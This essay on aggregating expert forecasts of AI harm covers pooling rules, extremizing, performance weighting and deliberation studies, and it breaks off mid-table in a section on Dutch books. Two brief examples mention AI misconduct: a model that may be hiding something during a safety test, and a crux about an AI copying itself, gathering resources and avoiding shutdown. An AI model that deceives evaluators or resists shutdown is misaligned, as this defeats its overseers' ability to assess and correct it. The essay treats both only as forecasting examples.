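The geometric pool starts from odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The five assessors' odds are 1/99, 1/49, 1/19, 1/9 and 2/3. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives about 0.060, and converting back (0.060 divided by 1.060) gives 5.7%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that this is most naturally seen as an average of log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 50% to 9%, so a forecaster who gives a very low probability has a lot of influence.

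The geometric pool also has a guarantee, but for the log loss instead of the Brier score. Its log loss is never higher than the assessors' average. The geometric mean of the five probabilities of harm is 0.0525, and that of the five probabilities of no harm is 0.8698. These sum to 0.922, so the pool divides both by 0.922 to make them sum to 1. The division puts the pool's log loss below the assessors' average by −ln(0.922), or 0.081, whether or not the harm happens. The choice between the linear and the geometric pool is therefore partly a choice about how heavily to penalize a forecaster who was nearly certain and wrong.

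Suppose the company delays any release with more than a 10% chance of serious harm. It would delay this one if it used the mean of 11.6%, but not if it used the median of 5% or the geometric pool of 5.7%. Someone who sees the five answers before choosing the averaging method can therefore choose the decision, which is a good reason to fix the method in advance.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that for any two forecasts, the mean and the geometric pool fall on the same side of 50%, so a group could use either to decide whether something is more likely than not. But companies and regulators worried about disasters will usually want to act at probabilities well below 50%, where the choice between the two matters.

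### What the forecasters know

The right rule depends on why the forecasters disagree. Tammet and his coauthors simulated several sources of disagreement and worked out the correct probability for each. The mean is exactly right when the forecasts describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. In their example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if she means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the correct probability is 55%. Two AI assessors could differ in the same way if one assumes that thieves will steal the model's weights and the other assumes they won't.

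The geometric pool does better than the mean if the assessors have all read the same test report and differ only because each misreads it a little. Suppose the report justifies a 2% chance of harm, but one reader overstates the odds fivefold and reports 9.3%, while another understates them fivefold and reports 0.4%. The geometric pool recovers 2%, whereas the mean is 4.8%, more than double. Probabilities near zero can be wrong by much more upward than downward, so equal and opposite misreadings of the odds don't cancel in the mean.

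These rules fail when forecasters have different pieces of evidence. Suppose everyone knows that serious harm follows 2% of comparable releases. One assessor finds a flaw in the model's safeguards and raises her estimate to 10%. Another discovers that a dangerous group has been trying to get access and also raises his to 10%. Each discovery multiplies the odds by about 5.4. If the two are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the odds twice and reach about 38%, but the mean, the median and the geometric pool all give 10%.

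### Extremizing

Extremizing tries to recover what averaging loses in this case. Let b be the log-odds of the base rate that everyone starts from, and suppose forecaster i has evidence worth eᵢ, so that she reports b + eᵢ. With n independent pieces of evidence, the correct log-odds are

b + (e₁ + … + eₙ) = b + n × (average reported log-odds − b).

So the correct answer is n times as far from the base rate as the average is. If all the forecasters have the same evidence, it should be counted only once, so the multiplier is 1. For real groups, the multiplier is somewhere between 1 and n. When the base rate is 50%, b is zero, and the formula reduces to multiplying the average log-odds by some number greater than 1.

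Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two justifications for the practice in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Random error near the ends of the scale pushes the mean toward 50%, though it doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the mean of the log-odds. Forecasters also give less extreme probabilities because they know other people have evidence they lack, and this affects all three measures. If everyone says 60% for different reasons, their combined evidence justifies much more confidence than 60%.

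There is good evidence that extremizing can help. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presented a formula with one adjustable parameter that beat several widely used methods on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events. But somebody has to choose the parameter, and *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) showed that the best value depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Close teammates need little extremizing and people with very different sources need a lot, according to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015). In one of Tammet's simulations, two forecasters each had one shared and one private observation. Even the best multiplier, 1.2, left a noticeable error, because the right adjustment depended on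 the observations each time.

For rare harms, the larger danger is moving the forecast in the wrong direction. Many methods push the average away from 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that the average should instead move away from the base rate. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, they would call a 40% forecast of rain more extreme than a 30% one, though 40% is closer to 50%. The two assessors each said 10% when the base rate was 2%. Doubling the log-odds in the usual way turns their 10% into 1.2%, when the right answer is 38%.

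The five assessors' forecasts show how much depends on this choice. With a multiplier of 1.5, their geometric pool of 5.7% becomes 1.5% if the starting point is 50%, 4.3% if it is a base rate of 10%, and 12.9% if it is a base rate of 1%. Only the last result is over the company's 10% threshold. There is no agreed base rate for serious harm from a new kind of AI model, and disagreement over it may be why the five assessors differ. For this kind of question, an institution probably shouldn't extremize unless its forecasters can say what base rate they started from.

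Sometimes the average should become less extreme. Lichtendahl's group notes that experts often use similar models or have similar training, and that this shared information can reverse the adjustment. In the published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, their method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. This happened much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

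### Weighting by track record

An institution that wants the most accurate estimate should give its better forecasters more weight, if it can tell who they are. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes how the Good Judgment Project identified its most skilled forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, and gave them more weight in its averages while keeping the benefits of a crowd. Identifying skilled forecasters this way requires many resolved questions per person, which a panel on AI harm won't have.

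Roger Cooke's classical model gets around this by testing the experts. Analysts write questions whose answers they know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low estimate, a median and a high estimate. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low estimate and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If she is well calibrated, about 10% of the true values will fall outside her range.

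An expert's weight depends on two scores. Her calibration score is the probability, calculated with a standard statistical test, that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With ten questions, an expert whose ranges miss two true values scores about 0.83. Four misses give a score of about 0.10, and six give about 0.002. These figures assume that the misses split evenly between too high and too low, and that the true values inside her ranges split evenly above and below her medians. Her information score is higher for narrower ranges, so she can't do well by giving extremely wide ones.

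Each expert's weight is the product of her two scores, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cutoff. The combined forecast is a linear pool with these weights. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains that analysts choose the cutoff that makes the combined forecast score best on the same test questions. Calibration scores vary so much that a few people usually get most of the weight. If only one of the five AI assessors met the cutoff, the panel's forecast would be hers alone, which could be anywhere from 1% to 40%.

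Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* that only 133 of 516 experts in 49 studies passed a conventional 5% test of calibration. Cooke wrote in *Resources* magazine that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status. A lab that gave its most senior scientists the most weight would have no reason to expect a better forecast.

The case for performance weights rests mainly on Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies on the product of calibration and information. Almost all of the gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. *Attribution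 of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports a similar result from the World Health Organization's use of the model to trace disease to particular foods. Performance weights had the better combined score in 62% of cases, but equal weights were slightly better calibrated. Someone worried about rare disasters may not want to accept worse calibration for narrower ranges, because a narrow range is more likely to leave out the disaster.

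According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that ten test questions are too few to tell experts apart, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. In the 2019 paper, Cooke's group shuffled the experts' answers at random within each panel, which should make no difference if some people only looked better through luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. So the differences between experts are real, but it doesn't follow that ten questions can identify the best ones. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, each of seven experts could get all the weight or none, depending on which 13 of the 16 test questions the analysts used.

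Calleo adds that test questions often depend on one another. If a lab asked its assessors to predict a new model's results on a dozen similar benchmarks, one surprising training run could make every well-calibrated person wrong a dozen times. In simulations with related questions, the standard test failed up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%. AI risk is also harder to assess because few people know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists that scarcity, along with the cost of eliciting judgments, and calls calibration against ground truth a key unresolved challenge. A lab could test its staff on benchmark scores or the number of flaws that outside testers will find, but it would only be guessing that people who do well on those questions are also better at judging the chance of a catastrophe.

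### One assessor against four

Suppose the assessor who said 40% now says 90%. The mean rises to 21.6%, and the median stays at 5%.

| Pooling rule | Original five | 40% becomes 90% | 1% becomes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.6% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric pool | 5.7% | 9.2% | 2.3% |

Her forecast alone had already put the mean above the company's 10% threshold. With the other four forecasts fixed, any forecast of hers above 32% would delay the release, so the mean offers little protection if she is confused or wants the delay for other reasons. The geometric pool is more vulnerable to very low forecasts. A single optimist who moves from 1% to 0.01% cuts it by more than half, and one forecast of exactly zero makes it zero whatever the others think.

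With a small panel and rare harms, though, the outlier may be the only person who has seen the evidence, and taking the median would mean ignoring her however good her reasons were. One argument for the mean is that if exactly one of the five is right and nobody knows which, each has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall probability of harm is the mean of their forecasts. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this kind of argument for a person who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea whom to trust. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric pool is about 3.2%.

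An institution doesn't have to give her exactly a fifth of the weight, and it can work out how much trust in her would change its decision. The other four assessors average 4.5%. If she says 90%, the combined probability passes 10% once the institution thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that she is right and they are wrong. If she says 40%, that chance has to be more than about 15%. Working this out is more useful to managers than asking whether they believe her, because they could think she is probably wrong and still have to delay the release. It also seems worth finding out what she has seen before settling on a weight.

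The mean is safer for probabilities than for quantities such as deaths or dollars. No one can give a probability above 100%, so one member of a panel of five can move its mean by at most 20 percentage points, but an estimate of casualties has no such limit. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' single-number estimates of quantities contain errors so extreme that their averages may never converge, and that adding more experts makes the averages worse. He recommends asking experts for whole probability distributions and combining those. A lab that wants to estimate the expected damage from a model, as well as its chance of causing harm, would do well to follow this advice.

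### Effort and shared sources

The need to motivate effort is no reason to prefer a market to a survey, because a company can pay survey respondents by a proper scoring rule that exactly matches the market's reward. Advocates of markets object that a survey gives people no reason to work hard, since someone can type 5% in ten seconds, whereas a trader who does that may lose money. With a scoring rule, the respondent has the same incentive as the trader. A trader who had good reason to move Hanson's market maker from 5% to 2% expected to earn $12. A respondent who submits 2% would expect the same $12 if the company scored her against a 5% starting forecast with the same logarithmic formula.

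Cost is a better reason, because the market maker pays for a correction once, while everyone who submits it to a poll is paid. If five people each read the test logs and report 2%, the poll costs five times as much. But the company gets five separate readings, which is useful if the logs are easy to misread.

A more serious objection is that the respondents may all have relied on the same sources. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of an n-person average then has variance

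σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If forecasters' errors are independent, averaging five forecasts cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single forecaster's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five forecasts cut it only to 60%, and a hundred cut it to 50.5%. At that correlation, no panel, however large, can have a lower variance than the average of two independent forecasters. So if one flawed evaluation misled everyone at a lab, averaging forecasts from the whole staff would give a precise estimate that still contained the shared error.

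Markets also have this problem, since traders read the same documents. A poll organizer can at least ask each person what they relied on and look for clusters. She can also recruit outsiders with different sources and collect the forecasts before anyone sees anyone else's. Sarma and colleagues found that sharing evidence doesn't always make AI experts agree. When people disagree, averaging cancels some of the differences in how they read the evidence, but it can't correct for anything the evidence left out.

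## Structured deliberation

Structured deliberation makes it routine to ask forecasters for their reasons. The mean of the five assessors' forecasts is 11.6% whether the one who said 40% has found a real flaw in the model or misread the question, and changing the weights or the pooling rule won't show which. Somebody has to ask her, much as Anthropic held follow-up conversations after its survey of 16 staff.

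Showing people each other's probabilities doesn't replace sharing the evidence behind them, as an example in *Collective intelligence in science* shows. In a version set in an AI lab, a model has behaved oddly in a safety test, and there are three equally likely explanations: the model was hiding something, the test was faulty, or the model had seen the test during training. One engineer has ruled out a faulty test, and another has ruled out the training explanation. Each now puts the chance that the model was hiding something at 50%. If they told each other what they had found, both would be certain that it was. If they exchange only their probabilities, the result depends on what each assumes about the other's evidence. They stay at 50% if both assume they have ruled out the same explanation, and they settle at about 69% if they think every degree of overlap in their evidence is equally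 likely.

The reasons people give can also show that they were answering different questions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, one of which was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient. The low ratings for this risk may not mean that the experts thought it unimportant. Their written comments showed that many had struggled with the question because the severity scale had no place for harm to an AI system, and the study left those ratings out of its main charts. On another risk, biased AI, one expert read two colleagues' comments and asked what the harm should be measured against. Some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain patients, who then miss out on transplants, but the alternative might be an expensive test that their insurance doesn't cover.

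Forecasters sometimes neglect a relevant factor. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, one participant lowered their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe from 21% to 18%, mainly because they had thought harder about regulation, which had barely figured in their original model.

Deliberation also gives a regulator the reasons it needs to defend its conclusions. An agency that delays a model because a contract trades at 12 cents can't say what the traders knew, but a panel can publish its reasons, and the company can try to rebut them one by one.

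### How the procedures work

RAND, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method during the Cold War. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, had seven experts take the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs would be needed to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. The experts never met. The organizers sent them a series of questionnaires, asked for their reasoning, and passed on the considerations that individuals had raised without saying who had raised them. By the end the answers were much closer together.

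Later versions follow the same steps. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing or all the planned rounds are done, and the organizers then report a median or mean. Anonymity lets senior people back down without embarrassment. But participants can't easily cross-examine one another, and the facilitator strongly influences which arguments people notice.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a live discussion to this. Researchers at the University of Melbourne tested it in the intelligence tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Participants first investigate the question on their own and privately give their lowest and highest plausible probabilities and a best guess. They then see everyone's answers and discuss them, mainly to clear up ambiguous wording and test each other's evidence. The facilitator doesn't push for agreement. Each person then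 makes a second private estimate, so they can change their answer or keep it without telling the group. The organizers aggregate these estimates by formula, often a plain mean.

Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them to predict 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and the discussion round improved both. That is encouraging for a panel on AI harm, though such a panel would not have the decades of monitoring data that exist for the reef.

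Adversarial collaboration is for people who already know they disagree. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and the two then agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. For forecasters, this means looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's probability. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring development by 2030. If it happened, she would drop to 6.2%, and if it didn't, she would rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their likelihood, these two figures average to her original 25%, as they must if her probabilities are coherent.

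### What discussion does to a group

Groups often fail to bring out what their members know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was better than the others on the full information. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose that candidate. Other groups had the same information between them, but each member had only part of it, selected so that the best candidate looked weaker. Psychologists call this setup a hidden profile. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate. Stasser and Titus concluded that in discussion, groups dwell on facts that everyone already has and on facts that support members' initial preferences. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) reviewed 25 years of such experiments and found that groups with a hidden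 profile were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups with full information.

In a lab, the only engineer who has read a worrying test log is in the same position as a student holding the one fact in favor of the best candidate. When participants write down their reasons, the facilitator can circulate her point even if no one would have picked it up in conversation.

Seeing other people's answers can make a group look more certain without making it more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions on topics such as Swiss crime statistics. They answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw nobody else's answers, some saw the group's average, and some saw every answer. Among those who saw other people's answers,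 the answers converged and confidence rose, but collective error didn't fall.

The arithmetic of averaging explains much of this. Suppose each of the five AI assessors sees the mean and moves halfway toward it. Their estimates become 6.3%, 6.8%, 8.3%, 10.8% and 25.8%. The mean is still 11.6%, but the variance has fallen by three quarters, so an observer would think they largely agreed, even though nobody has learned anything about the model. The extra safeguards are worthwhile above 8%, so three assessors would now buy them, up from two. If instead only the assessor who said 40% moves, dropping to 10% to avoid being the outlier, the mean falls to 5.6% and the company skips the safeguards.

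Exchanging arguments can produce more accurate estimates than averaging individual answers. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018) reports an experiment with 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires. People first answered general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, on their own. They then formed groups of five, discussed some of the questions for about a minute each, and agreed on answers. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. In a smaller follow-up experiment, participants reported reaching their answers mostly by exchanging arguments and less by averaging their numbers.

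The results probably differ partly because people in the Buenos Aires groups heard each other's reasons, while the Zurich students saw only each other's estimates. The Buenos Aires groups also stayed independent of one another, so a mistake in one couldn't spread to the rest. A lab with 20 assessors might therefore do better with four separate panels of five than with everyone in one room. But both experiments used questions with known answers. People can usually think of something relevant to a question about the Eiffel Tower within a minute, but they may not be able to do the same for a harm that nobody has seen.

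### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried deliberation on AI risk in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. In four stages, they worked alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

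The institute paid for accuracy and gave prizes for persuasive written reasons. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so for the long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

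| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion between superforecasters and experts did not materially change either group's views. Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explained only some of the gap between them. In a later survey, participants forecast the probability of extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median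 was still six times as high.

The format may have been partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the question by the time it came. Another doubted that such complex topics could be discussed well in written comment threads and had wanted calls. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

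Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates. Among the AI experts, the top fifth on this measure gave a median 3% chance of catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for the whole group. That top fifth was only five people, though, and predicting colleagues' opinions is a different skill from predicting the future. Superforecasters did better on this measure because they predicted other superforecasters well, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

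Some of the near-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

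The worried experts' advantage disappeared across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology, leaving the two groups about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's long-term risk estimates, so an institution can't use these short-term scores to decide whose view of catastrophe to trust. Pooling did help, since the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

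### Opponents looking for the questions that divide them

The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive format. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, whom staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others had recommended. Rosenberg and colleagues report that participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in moderated one-on-one calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. In the study, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

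The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This small convergence is only weak evidence that the debate changed minds, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

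Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap very well, since in a closing survey each side summarized the other's best arguments much as the other side put them. The disagreement also went beyond whether a few people would survive. The two sides' median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 32% and 1%.

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of the best four. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics said a real demonstration would worry them more than theoretical arguments did, and concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without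 one. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap for a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Part of the reason is that a skeptic at 0.1% can't expect to become much more worried. Her current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might later hold, weighted by their probability, so she can think there is at most a 10% chance that she will later reach 1% or more. The two sides were also uncertain about different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems do what their developers intend, while the skeptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. For each group, one highly informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds.

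The long-term forecasts were much closer. The skeptics gave a 90% chance and the concerned group an 88% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human well-being very low. But their median forecasts for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were far apart, at 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

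### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used a much larger panel and more ordinary risks. Participants qualified through experience or publications in AI risk and rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one. They gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, they saw charts of the group's ratings and other participants' anonymous comments, with summaries written by AI, and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

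For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The expert did this twice, first assuming that institutions carried on as usual and then assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

Under the first assumption, the mean chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for concentration of power. The mean was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, it fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and stayed above 10% for five risks.

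These numbers are far higher than the persuasion tournament's, whose AI experts gave 0.35% to a catastrophe by 2030. But a $100 billion loss is a much lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. The Delphi figures are also means, which a minority of very high answers can pull up, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Experts could also picture different events, with one thinking of a million deaths and another of an expensive wave of cybercrime. The scale had no place for a $50 billion loss, because the "severe" level stopped at $10 billion.

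The study can't show that deliberation brought the experts together on severity, because it reports pooled distributions and means for those questions without testing for consensus or tracking how the estimates moved between rounds. The experts still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. They agreed more on who was exposed. The study counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within a point of the median on a five-point scale, and 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings met this standard, against 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Saeri and colleagues think that evidence could in principle settle who is vulnerable. Another round of estimates won't settle who is responsible if, as they think, that disagreement is largely about values.

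### Does lasting disagreement mean that deliberation failed?

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two people must hold the same probabilities if they started with the same ones, updated them correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. Two groups that are at 0.12% and 20% after eight weeks must therefore fail to meet at least one of these conditions. They may have started from different assumptions, or one side may not be giving the other's opinion enough weight.

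Rosenberg and colleagues found signs that the skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Aumann's theorem doesn't imply that discussion should remove this difference, and no experiment before 2030 is likely to settle it.

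Among other experts, disagreement may owe more to ignorance of the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Discussion could teach them those ideas, though worry may lead people to read about safety as much as reading leads them to worry. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had read the arguments and could explain them, but remained unconvinced.

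So the disagreement there was probably real, but its size doesn't measure how uncertain experts are in general. The organizers chose skeptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. A mean of all 22 forecasts would mostly reflect how many people they invited from each side. How united each group looks also depends on whether forecasts are compared in percentage points or as ratios. The skeptics' opening forecasts ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, a 30-million-fold range, while the highest concerned forecast was only about 16 times the lowest. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

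An institution that had run this exercise would still need a pooling rule. If the final medians, 0.12% and 20%, are treated as two forecasts, their mean is about 10% and their geometric pool is 1.7%. The institution could also work out how much weight it would have to give the concerned group before its decision changed, as with the single worried assessor. If it would act on a 1% chance of catastrophe, about 4% would be enough. One skeptic had a similar threshold in mind, writing, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

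## Whether a group's inconsistent probabilities can be exploited

An institution will use its chosen pooling rule for many questions, and the resulting probabilities need to be consistent with one another. Suppose an agency puts the chance of a serious AI harm at 5% within one year and 3% within two, and will buy or sell contracts at those prices that pay $1 if the harm happens in that period. A bettor sells it the one-year contract for 5 cents and buys the two-year contract from it for 3 cents. If the harm happens in the first year, both contracts pay out and the payments cancel. If it happens in the second year, the agency owes the bettor a dollar. If it happens in neither year, neither contract pays. The bettor ends up at least 2 cents ahead in every case, without knowing anything about AI.

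A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable by a person's own probabilities but together guarantee that person a loss. Philosophers mostly use Dutch books to argue that an individual's probabilities should be coherent. It is less clear whether the argument also applies to an agency with many members.

### The argument for one person

The argument starts by assuming that someone whose credence in a claim is p should be willing to pay p dollars for a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true, and to sell it at the same price. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) adds the package principle, which holds that she should pay for two bets together the sum of what she should pay for each separately.

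The argument next uses a theorem that if her credences break the rules of probability, some set of bets at her own prices guarantees her a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that the argument also needs the converse, which two mathematicians proved separately in 1955: if her credences obey the rules, no finite set of such bets can guarantee a loss. Coherence therefore protects her from a guaranteed loss, and the argument concludes that she ought to be coherent.

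The weakest step is the conclusion that incoherent probabilities are a fault because a bettor could exploit them. A person with incoherent probabilities can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bettor, and the same prices would guarantee them a profit if the other person took the opposite side of each bet. Frank Ramsey, who first suggested the argument in the 1920s, gave a reason that survives these objections. He thought an incoherent person's choices would depend on how the options were presented, which is a fault even if nobody ever takes their money.

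### What changes for an institution

An institution's probability works like a price whenever a decision depends on it. An agency that requires safeguards whenever the chance of harm is above 8% is in effect buying insurance at up to 8 cents per dollar of coverage. If it only publishes its panel's average for information, it hasn't offered anyone a price, and the exploitation argument doesn't apply.

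A bookie can exploit the group only if its members also share their money. *Bets on Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2011) describes a husband and wife who disagree about some claim. A bookie can sell a bet on it to the more confident spouse, buy the same bet from the other at a lower price, and keep the difference. If the couple share a bank account, they are certain to lose money. If they keep their money separate, one of them will win. Two departments that disagree and spend from one budget can be exploited in the same way as the couple with the shared account.

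An institution, like a person, can reasonably accept either of two bets or purchases but not both. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might take either of two $2 bets but would be foolish to take both. Likewise, an agency might be willing to order either of two expensive inspections but unable to pay for both.

Bovens and Rabinowicz at first thought they had found a Dutch book against a group whose members were all rational, started with the same beliefs and wanted the same thing. In their example, three people share a purse, and each wears a hat whose color, black or white, was decided by a separate coin toss. In the dark, each gives a 3/4 chance that the hats are not all the same color, so any of them would pay a bookie $3 of the group's money for a contract that pays $4 if the hats are not all the same color. When the lights come on, each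 sees the other two hats but not her own. At least one person must see two hats of the same color, and her probability falls to 1/2. The bookie then offers to buy the contract back from her for $2. If she agrees, the group has lost $1 whatever the colors are.

The plan can fail if she considers what her colleagues can see. If the hats differ, she is the only one tempted to sell, and selling costs the group $2. If the hats are all the same, the other two are also tempted, and the group makes $2 even if she leaves the sale to them. If she expects her colleagues to sell whenever they see matching hats, staying out is worth $1 to the group on average and selling is worth nothing, so the bookie can't count on finding a seller. People who bet with a group's money have to consider what their colleagues know, so the bets they accept may not match their credences. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that this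 reason for not selling doesn't apply when only one member could be willing to sell, as with the married couple.

### Three members and three outcomes

These complications disappear if an institution adopts one group credence and acts on it, because it then has one budget and one set of betting prices. But the rule it uses to pool its members' credences can still make it incoherent, even when every member is coherent.

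Say a test runs until one of three safeguards fails, and three members estimate which will fail first.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B | Safeguard C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
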